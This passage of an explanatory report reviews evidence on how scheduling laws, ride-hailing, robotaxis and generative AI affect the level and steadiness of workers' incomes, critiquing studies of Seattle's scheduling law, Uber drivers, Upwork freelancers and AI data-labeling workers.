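|---|---|---|
| Got at least two weeks' notice | 43% | +11 |
| Had last-minute changes without extra pay | 70% | −13 |
| Had to be on call | 26% | −7 (borderline) |
| Closed the store, then opened it | 37% | −6 (borderline) |
| Had a shift cancelled without pay | 14% | −3 (not significant) |
| Were very or pretty happy | 76% | +7 |
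| Slept well | 30% | +11 |
| Had at least one material hardship | 60% | −10 |
| Reported psychological distress | 30% | not significant |

Material hardship here means things like going hungry, falling behind on bills or putting off medical care.

The sleep result is the most convincing because it matches the Gap experiment, which used random assignment. The fall in hardship is surprisingly large, since the average worker faced about 2.8 of six kinds of unpredictability before the law, and the law reduced that number by only 0.5. Harknett and colleagues also used the law as an instrumental variable to estimate what would happen if all unpredictability disappeared. In that simulation, hardship falls from 64 to 19 percent of workers and good sleep rises from 31 to 80 percent. Those figures assume that a change about six times as large as Seattle's would have proportional effects, so they shouldn't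 guide expectations.

The researchers also had no data from years before the law to check whether Seattle and the other cities had been following parallel trends, so a local change in wages or rents could look like an effect of the law. The effects were somewhat smaller when they compared Seattle with places just outside the city limits. The researchers suggest that employers there had changed their schedules too, but a region-wide trend would produce the same pattern.

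The law's lack of effect on distress is also hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which distress was strongly linked to cancelled shifts. That link may reflect differences between the workers who get good schedules and those who get bad ones, rather than harm from the cancellations. Or the law may have hardly reduced cancellations, which would make it a poor test of their effect.

### Fewer hours, less flexibility and unreliable answers

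Employers have long argued that scheduling rules raise labor costs and force them to cut wages or benefits or change how they hire, as Maurer (2026) reported in *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability*. The best evidence on their side comes from the economist Aaron Yelowitz, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full Time Work* (2022), he found that laws in San Francisco, Seattle, New York City and Oregon raised part-time work by about 9 percentage points, and he attributed two-thirds of the increase to workers who hadn't chosen shorter hours.

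If that were right, the laws would have cost workers a lot of income. But the survey data he used identify covered workers only roughly, and the laws apply mainly to large chains. A 9-point rise in part-time work across a group that includes many uncovered workers would require an even larger rise among the covered ones. Direct studies of covered workers have not found such a rise. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) analyzed five laws together and found no sign that employers offset them by cutting other aspects of job quality, including usual weekly hours. One exception was Chicago, where the Harvard Kennedy School reports a slight loss of hours.

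Employment also seems to have held steady. *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes* (Pickens and Sojourner, 2025) found no effect on employment in New York City's fast-food sector. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* suggests this may be because penalties for cutting shifts encourage employers to schedule fewer people, penalties for adding shifts encourage them to schedule more, and the two effects roughly cancel out. An unchanged total can still hide losses for some workers. In Oregon, a study covered in Schneider and Harknett's 2026 review found that employment and hours rose for men and fell for women.

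Some workers also like irregular hours. Yelowitz quotes one who feared that a statewide version of Seattle's law would stop her from picking up extra shifts at events and parties. Schneider and Harknett cite a Federal Reserve survey in which half of workers preferred a stable job to a variable one that paid somewhat more, so a large group did not. Workers can have both notice and flexibility, though. At Gap, 62 percent of part-timers with access to the shift-swapping app used it, and staff in those stores were more likely to report having a say in which days they worked. But people worked about an hour less than scheduled in weeks when they used the app.

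The Seattle results rely on workers' own reports, a limitation that CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a US Labor Department review, also notes. A worker who always exaggerates will do so before and after the law, so that error mostly cancels out. The bigger risk is that publicity about the law made Seattle workers more positive about their jobs. Employers' records offer a partial check. Kwon and Raman used schedules from three large employers and found that average notice rose by 6 percent in Los Angeles and Philadelphia and 35 percent in Chicago, though the published version of their paper covers only Los Angeles. If the usual notice was ten days, 6 percent is about half a day. They found no change in how consistent workers' days and start times were.

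### The laws in 2025 and 2026

Nine U.S. local governments and the state of Oregon had such scheduling laws by July 2026, according to Schneider and Harknett, who count the city and county of Los Angeles as one. Most of the laws require 14 days' notice and extra pay for late changes. San Francisco's was the first, in 2015. Los Angeles County's law, which is separate from the city's and covers only unincorporated areas, took effect in July 2025.

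Enforcement seems to matter more than a law's wording. Schneider and colleagues pooled five laws and found that the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points overall, but by 25 in New York City and 5 in Philadelphia. They attribute New York's larger increase to its strong enforcement and high penalties. Cancellations and on-call shifts did not fall measurably across the five laws. In *Payment for schedule changes under Fair Workweek laws in three U.S. cities*, Lambert and Henly (2025) report that most covered workers in a 2024 survey of 1,781 workers in Chicago, Seattle and New York received pay for changed schedules.

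Congress has not passed the Schedules That Work Act, which would set similar rules nationwide. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further by regulating the amount of work as well as advance notice of shifts. Employers will have to offer workers on zero-hours and low-hours contracts a guaranteed number of hours that reflects what they regularly work, and pay them for shifts cancelled late. The government planned to bring these rules into force in 2027.

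The closest American equivalent is New York City's rule for fast-food workers. Since 2021, it has required employers to keep schedules regular and barred them from cutting a worker's hours by more than 15 percent without consent or a genuine economic reason. Elsewhere, an employer who posts the schedule on time can usually give someone 30 hours one week and 15 the next without paying extra.

### What carries over to AI

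If AI improved forecasts enough for managers to post accurate schedules two weeks ahead, late changes would become rarer and sleep would probably improve, but the part-timers in the earlier example would still go from $240 to $160 in a slow week. AI could therefore make schedules more predictable and pay more volatile, even if employers complied fully with a law like Seattle's. Neither the Gap experiment nor the Seattle evaluation tested that combination.

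The findings apply most directly where software cancels or moves shifts at short notice, although the data predate today's AI tools. They apply poorly to ride-hailing, where an algorithm can change the pay for each trip and there are no shifts to post in advance. They apply even less to office workers who permanently lose their salaries, because advance notice does not replace lost income.

Forecasting software helped create these schedules, but the coalition of workers, organizers and unions that campaigned against them won rules on notice and pay, and the laws' common provisions do not regulate the software. People may respond to AI-driven swings in pay in the same way, by demanding better treatment from employers without making AI the issue.

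## Ride-hailing drivers: gig pay, lost jobs and debt

A cashier who loses a six-hour shift and has a suitable car can drive for Uber or Lyft that evening instead. Driving is a form of gig work, which means paid tasks found through an online platform, without guaranteed hours or pay. It can steady a household's income by filling gaps left by another job, but it can also make that income less stable because the platform decides what each trip pays and how many trips a driver gets. The evidence that driving cushions income losses is fairly good, but it mostly dates from 2012 to 2018, before drivers had to compete with driverless taxis.

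### What happens before someone starts driving

Uber's own records begin when a driver signs up, so they can't show what led the person to do it. The economist Dmitri Koustas avoided this problem in *What Do Big Data Tell Us About Why People Take Gig Economy Jobs?* (2019) by using records from a personal finance app whose users had linked their bank accounts, credit cards and bills. He followed about 17,000 people for three months before and after their first gig payment, usually from Uber or Lyft.

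Drivers' other income fell throughout the three months before they started gig work and for about a month afterwards, reaching a low of $115 a week below its earlier level. Their savings net of credit card debt dropped by more than $400 before the first gig payment and then stabilized.

Gig income was about $200 a week at first and fell to about $100 after three months, counting the weeks when people didn't drive. Over 13 weeks, drivers made $1,550 after gasoline and lost $900 of income from other sources. Koustas didn't measure taxes or wear on the car, so the true surplus was smaller than the $650 difference.

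Koustas suggests that these people may have cut back other work on purpose to prepare for driving, or may have lost hours or a job. The second explanation is more likely, since the share of them with less than $100 in the bank rose in the weeks before they started driving.

Koustas tested cause and effect more directly in *Consumption Insurance and Multiple Jobs*, which measures how closely drivers' spending followed the pay from their main job. Someone may work fewer hours because they plan to spend less, so Koustas used only the changes in pay that a driver shared with coworkers. People also choose when to start driving, so he used the date of Uber's launch in each city as an instrumental variable for that choice.

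Among all workers in the data, a 10 percent fall in pay went with a spending cut of about 3.3 percent. After people started driving, their spending became over 80 percent less sensitive to their main pay, which would shrink that cut to less than 0.7 percent. The improvement came entirely from months when pay fell, while spending responded to pay rises just as before, as one would expect if people drive to get through bad weeks.

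Koustas also estimated that households would pay about $1,800 a year to be able to add hours whenever they wanted. That is close to the low end of what Ganong and colleagues estimate a worker on $48,000 would give up for a steady paycheck. Both numbers come from economic models and could be far off, but they suggest that being able to make up lost hours is worth about as much as not losing them.

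JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Bridging the Gap* (2019) found a similar pattern in a second large set of bank records, which tracked payments from 128 platforms to 2.3 million families with Chase checking accounts. Families brought in an additional $150 to $250 a week from platforms after losing a job. Tax refunds barely changed how much people drove, apart from a small dip in the week the refund arrived. Men were more likely than women to use platforms to get through a job loss.

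Farrell and Greig (2016), in *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy*, found that earnings from platforms where people sell their labor offset dips in other income, while earnings from platforms where people sell goods or rent out property supplemented that income.

It is harder to say how much drivers keep after expenses. JPMorgan Chase Institute concedes that even drivers probably find the full costs of driving difficult to work out. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reports a lower estimate from Koustas than the $1,550 against $900 above, with driving replacing an average of 73 percent of the income lost from a main job. Either estimate would mean that driving made up most of the loss.

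But these losses were mostly modest. Driving makes up for temporary drops in income much better than for lasting ones. Two weeks of driving at $200 a week would close the $400 gap that the worker on alternating pay faces in a low month. Someone laid off from a job paying $4,000 a month, with $3,200 in monthly bills, would get about $870 a month from the same driving, roughly a quarter of those bills.

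### Uber's arrival and laid-off workers' debts

A layoff is a harder test. The most detailed study of it is *Gig Labor* (Fos, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021), a draft of a paper published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025. It examines whether laid-off workers who could drive for Uber relied less on unemployment insurance and debt. Uber didn't tell the researchers who its drivers were, so they compared people who could have driven with people who couldn't.

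The researchers compared laid-off people whose cars were 10 to 15 years old with those whose cars were 15 to 20 years old, in cities with and without Uber. UberX, the company's standard service, generally required a car less than 15 years old, so someone with a 14-year-old car could sign up and someone with a 16-year-old car could not, though the two were probably similar in most other ways. UberX reached about 120 metropolitan areas at different times between June 2012 and February 2016, starting with the largest.

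The method adds a third comparison to the usual difference-in-differences:

effect of Uber = (change after layoff for newer cars − change after layoff for older cars) with Uber − (the same difference) without Uber

Suppose that in cities without Uber, a layoff raises the share of people behind on a debt by 3 points among those with newer cars and by 4 points among those with older ones. In cities with Uber, the increases are 2.5 and 4 points. The gap between the groups is 1 point without Uber and 1.5 points with it, so the researchers would credit Uber with reducing the increase by half a point. This comparison cancels out the effect of a local recession, which would hurt both groups, and any general tendency for people with newer cars to cope better.

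The data came from Equifax, a credit bureau that also handles unemployment claims for employers and could link each person's credit file to their layoff, benefit payments and car registration. The researchers kept only job losses that employers attributed to a lack of work or to the firm's own troubles, which excluded quits and most firings. This left about 263,000 layoffs, and the researchers followed each person for a year before and after.

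The estimates changed between the draft and the published version. Two of the researchers' universities have summarized the published version (Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* and a release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business).

| Effect of Uber on laid-off workers who could drive | 2021 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving unemployment benefits | −3.8% | −3.3% |
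| Total debt | −$789 | −$689 |
| Chance of being behind on a debt | −3.8% | −4.9% |
| Implied yearly saving on unemployment benefits | $1.53 billion | $492–750 million |

These effects are small. In the draft, the chance of being behind on some debt in a given month after a layoff fell by about half a percentage point, from 13.7 percent. But the averages include everyone with a suitable car, most of whom presumably never drove for a ride-hailing service.

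If driving halved the chance of falling behind, about one in ten eligible workers would have had to drive to produce the overall 4.9 percent fall. That seems high but not absurd for people who have just lost their jobs. The $689 average reduction in debt is harder to believe. Each of those drivers would need to owe $6,890 less, which is 34 weeks of driving at $200 a week with every dollar going to keep debt down.

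The make-up of the debt is also odd. In the draft, home loans, including home equity credit lines, made up $507 of the $789, and credit card balances hardly changed. If people were driving to avoid putting groceries on a card, card balances should have changed more than home loans. The result on missed payments deserves more trust than the one on debt. Jordan Nickerson, one of the researchers, told the Foster School that they couldn't properly gauge the size of the effect.

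The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. The gap between owners of newer and older cars didn't change in the two years before Uber arrived, as it should have if Uber had picked cities where newer-car owners were already doing better. The kind of people who got laid off didn't change either. In a broader sample, the effects on benefits and debt looked larger for people who had bought their cars than for people with leases, which usually limit mileage.

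Uber also made the most difference where unemployment benefits were lowest. In 2014, the maximum weekly benefit was $679 in Massachusetts and $235 in Mississippi. The researchers split the states by this maximum and found a statistically significant drop in missed payments only in the less generous half. So Uber partly made up for weak unemployment insurance.

Driving could still make people worse off later if it keeps them from finding a regular job. Fos and colleagues found that the effects held, though they were mostly smaller, among people who were back on a regular payroll within a year, so many seem to have used driving as a bridge between jobs. Laid-off workers who could drive for a ride-hailing service took about a week longer to find a new job, but that job paid $81 a month more. The researchers advise caution about these results because they could see new jobs only at employers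 that report pay to Equifax.

They also cite a contrasting 2019 study of tax returns by the economist Emilie Jackson. People on unemployment benefits who had access to gig work earned more than expected in the first year, but less two to four years later. Jackson thinks they had given up on traditional jobs. If so, gig work softened a temporary loss of income but helped make it a lasting one. The two studies cover different groups, since Jackson looked only at people who had claimed benefits, so neither refutes the other.

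### How the app sets pay

All of this treats driving as a fallback for people whose main income comes from elsewhere. For people who drive for a living, the pay itself is the problem. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, notes that drivers have no say over fares, their own pay or Uber's commission.

For years Uber paid drivers set rates per mile and per minute. At $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, for example, a six-mile, 20-minute trip paid $10, or more if a surge multiplier applied at busy times. Drivers didn't learn the destination or the pay before accepting, but they could calculate what a trip was worth and what a normal week should bring in.

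Uber has since moved many markets, including Britain in 2023, to a system in which an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip. Drivers see the amount before deciding whether to accept. The passenger's fare no longer determines the driver's pay, and the same six-mile trip might pay $8 one evening and $12 the next. Drivers now know more about each trip they are offered, but they have a harder time predicting next week's earnings.

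The best evidence on how this affected pay is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025). University of Oxford researchers worked with British drivers and union organizers to collect the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips from before and after the change. They reported that drivers earned less per hour under the new system and that Uber took a larger share of fares. Pay and the supply of trips became less predictable, drivers waited longer between trips, and pay varied more between drivers.

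Uber disputed the findings and pointed to its guarantee that British drivers earn at least the minimum wage. But the guarantee covers only the time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out, so it doesn't address the complaint about waiting.

A better reason for doubt is that the drivers volunteered their data, and people who think they are being underpaid are more likely to do that. The study also had no comparison group, so a rise in the number of drivers on the app could explain some of the longer waits and lower hourly pay, though it is harder to see how more drivers would raise Uber's share of the fare. And the Oxford study had trip records but no bank records, so the argument that less predictable gig pay leads to debt has to rely on evidence from hourly workers.

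Many drivers do value being able to choose their hours. Ipsos (2026), a polling company that studied the question for Uber, cites several studies that put a measurable money value on it, and also research finding that people who prefer independent work are more satisfied, while those who would rather have a traditional job report more stress. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, in *Suppliers and Demanders of Flexibility*, found that drivers who respond most to changes in pay earn more than the platform's average. (One of those researchers worked at Uber.)

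Drivers therefore choose some of the swings in their income, as when a student stops driving during exams. The earnings risk is in how much an hour of driving will bring in, which they don't choose. Someone who needs $200 a week has to drive 10 hours at $20 an hour and 12.5 hours at $16. Being free to work those extra hours helps, but the driver has to make up for lower hourly earnings by working longer.

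### Robotaxis and the shrinking fallback

Driverless taxis still carry very few passengers. Uber put them at 0.1 percent of ride-hailing trips worldwide, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (February 2026). By September they made up less than 0.5 percent of Uber's own trips, according to HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*.

Robotaxis are spreading quickly, though. In November 2026, Uber and its partners Lucid and Nuro began testing cars without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area (Gil, 2026, *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). The companies originally planned to deploy at least 20,000 vehicles over six years. In December, driverless cars from the Hyundai-owned company Motional started carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi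 service in Las Vegas*). Goldman Sachs forecasts that the United States will have about 35,000 robotaxis by 2030, with 8 percent of the ride-hailing market (Fortune, 2026).

Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (May 2026) concedes that many drivers may eventually get fewer trips because of robotaxis, and that some of them fall back on driving when other income fails. New jobs maintaining and supervising the cars are unlikely to absorb most of those affected. Uber reports that drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles spent less of their time carrying passengers in 2025 and earned less per hour.

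Uber also estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. At that rate, Goldman's 35,000 vehicles would do the work of 140,000 people. But 61 percent of Uber's drivers and couriers worldwide work fewer than 20 hours a week on the app, so the work of four drivers may be closer to two full-time jobs.

Uber has a commercial reason to warn about this. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs its own booking app in some cities, so Uber earns nothing from those rides. Uber wants robotaxis and human drivers to share one platform, which it calls a hybrid network. It says drivers' earnings have held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where its app offers both, but have fallen in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where drivers compete against separate apps. The paper doesn't give the size of the decline in California or adjust for other differences between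 the cities, such as how many robotaxis are on the road. It's weak evidence for hybrid networks and somewhat better evidence that robotaxis reduce drivers' pay, since Uber would rather not tell drivers that.

Some support comes from Gridwise, an app that helps drivers track their earnings. Its data show that pay per trip in American cities with robotaxis fell relative to the national average between July 2024 and July 2025. Sarah O'Connor reported this in *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), a September column that ran in The Irish Times. Her main argument is that official statistics are poor at catching the damage to drivers. Drivers have no employer to lay them off, so she expects them to get fewer tasks and earn less, but a few trips in the survey week are enough for a driver to count as employed.

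The most important question for AI and income is whether driving will still be available to people who lose other work. It failed as a fallback in 2020, when unemployment in the United States passed 14 percent. Uber and Lyft shrank much more than other sectors, as the economist David Autor pointed out in Walsh's *How the gig economy can reduce unemployment and debt*. Autor hesitated to call gig work a safety net because a real one "needs to be available all the time." Nickerson's team had found that Uber helped more in cities with struggling economies, which is a fair reply for ordinary downturns but not for one that hits ride-hailing itself.

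AI could cause that kind of downturn by cutting demand for office workers and drivers in the same years. Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers and 2,000 trips an hour that pay $10 each, so drivers make $20 an hour. Then robotaxis take a tenth of the trips and 200 laid-off office workers sign up to drive. Now 1,200 drivers share 1,800 trips and make $15 an hour. The newcomers have a worse fallback than Koustas's drivers had, and the existing drivers have taken a 25 percent pay cut that will probably last. Cheaper rides could soften the cut by attracting more passengers, but Uber concedes that robotaxis haven't lowered prices yet.

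China may be the first country to find out what happens when gig workers lose their jobs to automation. The number of people delivering food or driving for platforms there rose by 10 million in two years, to 53 million in 2025, as construction slumped and factories automated, according to a Beijing research center that O'Connor cites. In June 2026 the head of one of the country's largest online retailers said that robots would replace its 700,000 delivery workers sooner or later.

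Uber expects its number of drivers and couriers to keep growing for several years, and it may well be right. But that growth wouldn't show that drivers are doing fine, since in the example above the number of drivers rose by a fifth while each earned less.

Drivers will probably find it easier than most workers to connect a fall in income with AI, because they and their passengers can see a robotaxi's empty driver's seat. The reason an app offers $8 for a trip is harder for drivers to see. Uber has already lobbied in Washington, DC and New Jersey for rules that would make robotaxis share a platform with human drivers (Popa, 2026, *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*), and it has sided with a union to slow the rollout of driverless cars. The union doesn't expect that support to last. "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," said a former Uber executive quoted in the *Financial Times*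 and cited by HCAMag.

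## Online freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance writers and translators began losing work within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many find clients through websites such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and pay by the hour or a fixed price. Most jobs are short and the site records every contract, so researchers can see quickly when demand for a skill changes. The records cover only earnings on the site, which are a small side income for most freelancers.

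### The first months on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare writers, proofreaders and copyeditors with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's new jobs per month fell by 2 percent relative to the others, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent.

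The researchers repeated the test on designers and illustrators, using the 2022 releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent. This similar result for different workers at a different time makes it less likely that something other than ChatGPT caused writers' losses in late 2022.

The 2 percent figure is probably too low. The study also found that the chance of starting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points. Since the average chance was 18 percent, writers started jobs in about 7 percent fewer months (the study's own estimate is about 10 percent). In the months when they did start work, they took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, the 7 percent and 4.7 percent declines imply that the total number of jobs fell by about 11 percent.

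The gap comes from how the researchers handled months without work. Economists usually estimate percentage changes with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a similar function that accepts zeros. Changes in that function are close to percentages when the numbers are large, but far too small when most of the numbers are zero or one. For a related reason, the earnings estimate would have been larger if the researchers had counted pay in cents instead of dollars. Without the study's control variables, that estimate also shrinks to 3.5 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

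A good reputation didn't protect freelancers. Among writers, those with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about 9 percentage points more of their earnings than those without it. But Hui and colleagues recorded the badges in April 2023, after ChatGPT had already affected the market, and measures from before ChatGPT's release, such as the number of past jobs, gave weaker results. They call the larger losses for top freelancers "suggestive." Their Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, states the finding more firmly and reports that losses were still growing when the data ended.

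### Three years later

Data that stop in April 2023 can't show whether writers recovered later. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each job category's AI exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

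After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0 percent relative to an unexposed category. The gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters of the data, so the losses were still growing more than three years later.

These percentages are probably too low as well, because they measure the fall in each freelancer's contract count plus one, an adjustment made to handle zeros. For someone who usually gets one contract a quarter, a 9.6 percent fall takes "contracts plus one" from 2 to about 1.81, which leaves 0.81 contracts, a loss of 19 percent.

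The study's main question was what clients look for when they hire. For each quarter, a statistical model used freelancers' self-descriptions, education and past jobs, Upwork reputation, and hourly rates to predict how many contracts each would get. The researchers then calculated how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three factors fell by 7.8 percent after ChatGPT's release, and the contribution of hourly rates rose by 1.1 percent.

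The fall in the contribution of background information is partly automatic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand and at least one had to fall when demand did. Changes in who won work are better evidence. Freelancers with strong backgrounds had always won more contracts than others, but in the most exposed categories that lead shrank by an additional 6.2 percent, or 10.3 percent in the last four quarters. Work also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, by 7.9 percent in the last four quarters. The estimate for the whole period, 3.2 percent, is too imprecise to rule out no change.

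Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is turning freelance work into a commodity. If a cheap writer with a chatbot can produce roughly what an expensive one can, clients have less reason to pay for experience. The main weakness is that the researchers saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so a translator who halved her rate in 2024 to keep her clients would count as cheap throughout. They argue that rates change little over time, which would reduce the problem. Neither they nor Hui and colleagues can see people who closed their accounts, so both studies probably miss some of the worst losses.

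This could affect the steadiness of pay as well as its level. A strong reputation helps a freelancer win the next job, so if clients give it less weight, established freelancers can be less sure of next month's work. The study didn't test this, but it is a plausible inference from the results.

### Skills that gained

AI has also raised demand for some freelancers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for writing and translation fell, most sharply for short jobs. In fields where AI adds to what people can do, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a similar split between losses in language work and gains in technical work.

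Coding has not been uniformly safe, however. On another large platform, Demirci and colleagues found that posts for automation-prone writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI in their work, cites this figure. It calls the freelancers' situation the "adoption bind," since their clients can use the same tools instead of hiring them.

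The most recent evidence comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork that compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share and other work gained it. In the year to the first half of 2026, mobile app development gained the most share (2.3 percentage points), while web development, a closely related skill, lost the most (2.0 points).

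These figures are shares of posts, so a skill can gain share while the number of jobs falls. Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that AI and freelancers complement each other.

The same study found that projects involving AI were larger. Compared with other projects in the same category and month, their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, so freelancers with AI skills were mainly getting more work per project.

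That market is growing fast but is still a small part of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Upwork (2026). Total spending on the platform was $914 million, and the average contract was worth 9 percent more than a year earlier.

### Did freelancers' income become less steady?

The Upwork studies estimate average losses, so they don't directly show that income became more volatile. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much volatility could have changed.

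Suppose a freelancer earns a fixed sum in any month with work and nothing in other months, and call the chance of an empty month p. Average monthly income is then (1 − p) times the fixed sum, and the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)) times the fixed sum. Dividing the second by the first gives:

coefficient of variation = √(p ÷ (1 − p))

The fixed sum cancels out of the coefficient of variation, so in this model volatility depends only on the chance of a month without income. If every client cut rates by 20 percent, the freelancer would earn 20 percent less, but the coefficient of variation would stay the same.

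| Chance of an empty month | Average monthly pay, at $1,000 per month with work | Coefficient of variation | Chance that the next three months are all empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 0.506 | $494 | 1.01 | 13% |
| 0.60 | $400 | 1.22 | 22% |
| 0.82 | $180 | 2.13 | 55% |
| 0.832 | $168 | 2.23 | 58% |

The last column assumes that finding work in one month doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the next. Volatility changes little unless the chance of work changes a lot. For volatility to rise from 0.50 to 0.60, a freelancer has to lose one working month in five.

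The bottom two rows roughly match the first Upwork study, in which freelancers started no new job in 82 percent of months and ChatGPT raised that share by 1.2 percentage points. The coefficient of variation rises by only about 4 percent between those rows, but Upwork income was already extremely unsteady before ChatGPT. By comparison, the worker on alternating pay in the first section has a coefficient of 0.30.

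Income volatility measured in dollars falls slightly, from a standard deviation of $384 to $374, because there is less income left to vary. If a freelancer never gets another job, their income stays at zero and no longer varies at all.

The later losses could raise income volatility more. The freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's study got no contract in 52 percent of quarters. If the whole 9.6 percent fall came as extra quarters without a contract, that share would rise to about 60 percent in the most exposed categories, and the coefficient of variation of quarterly income would rise from 1.05 to 1.22, which is about the most the estimate allows. For the average freelancer in the study, who was only about a third as exposed as a translator, the coefficient would be about 1.10.

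But the averages don't show whether everyone had more gaps in work or a few people lost all their work. Suppose ten translators each work in half of all months, and a fifth of the work disappears. All ten could now work in 40 percent of months, which would make their income more volatile. Or two of them could lose all their clients while the other eight carry on as before, which would leave two people with a lasting loss but make nobody's income more volatile. Researchers could tell these cases apart by using Upwork's records to calculate each freelancer's share of months without work before and after ChatGPT's release.

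The model also leaves out variation in pay between working months, which raises volatility at every level but makes the effect of extra empty months proportionally smaller. If pay in working months had a coefficient of variation of 1, increasing the share of empty months from 0.50 to 0.60 would raise the overall coefficient from 1.73 to 2.00, a 16 percent increase instead of 22 percent.

Income volatility also depends on when clients pay. Suppose a freelancer who completed twelve $2,000 contracts a year, one each month, switches to four $6,000 contracts that last three months each. If clients pay on completion, eight months of the year bring no income, and the coefficient of variation of monthly income rises from 0 to 1.41. If clients pay in monthly installments, it stays at 0. The larger AI projects could therefore make freelancers' income either lumpier or steadier. Hui and colleagues could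 not have detected the difference because they counted all of a job's pay in the month it started.

The evidence fits a lasting loss of demand for certain skills better than a rise in month-to-month income swings, since the losses kept growing for three years instead of reversing. The surveys in *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025) also support this reading. Median monthly earnings on a freelance platform fell for both men and women, and fewer of them saw it as a long-term career. But that study was already under way in 2019, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

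Most people on Upwork earn little there. Average earnings in the first study were about $181 a month, so an 11 percent loss is only about $20. The loss may matter more to people who would have turned to freelancing after losing a salaried job, because AI could reduce demand for both kinds of work at once, as with ride-hailing.

### Labeling data and rating answers

Companies that build AI models also pay people, mostly through contractors and online platforms, to label images and text, rate a model's answers and write training examples. The evidence of unsteady income is more direct for these workers.

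From May to September 2024, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed 639 workers on two platforms that offer very small paid tasks (*Data Work in Egypt*, 2025). Respondents earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms for roughly 12 hours of work a week, while Egypt's minimum wage was about $147 a month. Three out of four depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

The researchers calculated the coefficient of variation of each person's platform earnings over the previous three months and grouped people by the result. The largest group had a coefficient above 100 percent. In the empty-month model, a worker with one empty month out of three has a coefficient of 71 percent, and a worker with two has 141 percent. A coefficient above 100 percent therefore usually means two months with little or no pay.

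Those figures probably exaggerate the swings. The researchers counted missing months as zero, so someone who skipped a question or had just joined could appear to have an extremely volatile income, and most respondents had used their platforms for less than seven months. Nearly half also had another job. Someone who earned a steady $147 elsewhere and averaged $59 from platforms, with two empty months in three, would have a coefficient of about 0.40 for total income, which is still higher than that of the worker on alternating pay.

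Slow payment adds to the problem. One Egyptian worker described earnings that an intermediary held for 39 days before they moved to PayPal, where they stayed until the start of the next month. Even a worker with steady tasks could struggle to pay rent on that schedule.

Data workers in the United States also report unpaid waiting. In a 2025 survey of 160 workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66 percent spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay for that time. A worker at the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours makes $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would cut the effective wage to $11.76 an hour.

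Suspensions are less frequent but cause larger losses. Thirty-one percent of respondents had experienced one, in most cases without pay. A worker on the platform Outlier lost three months of work before a manager got the account restored. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged it by mistake. The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it probably attracted people with complaints. It also didn't measure how pay changed from week to week, so it is better evidence of unpaid waiting than of volatility.

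Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from the AI-training platform Mindrift between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Many workers said they went weeks or months without tasks after signing up. A platform that pays only for completed tasks has little reason to limit sign-ups, since idle workers cost it almost nothing and let it fill large orders quickly.

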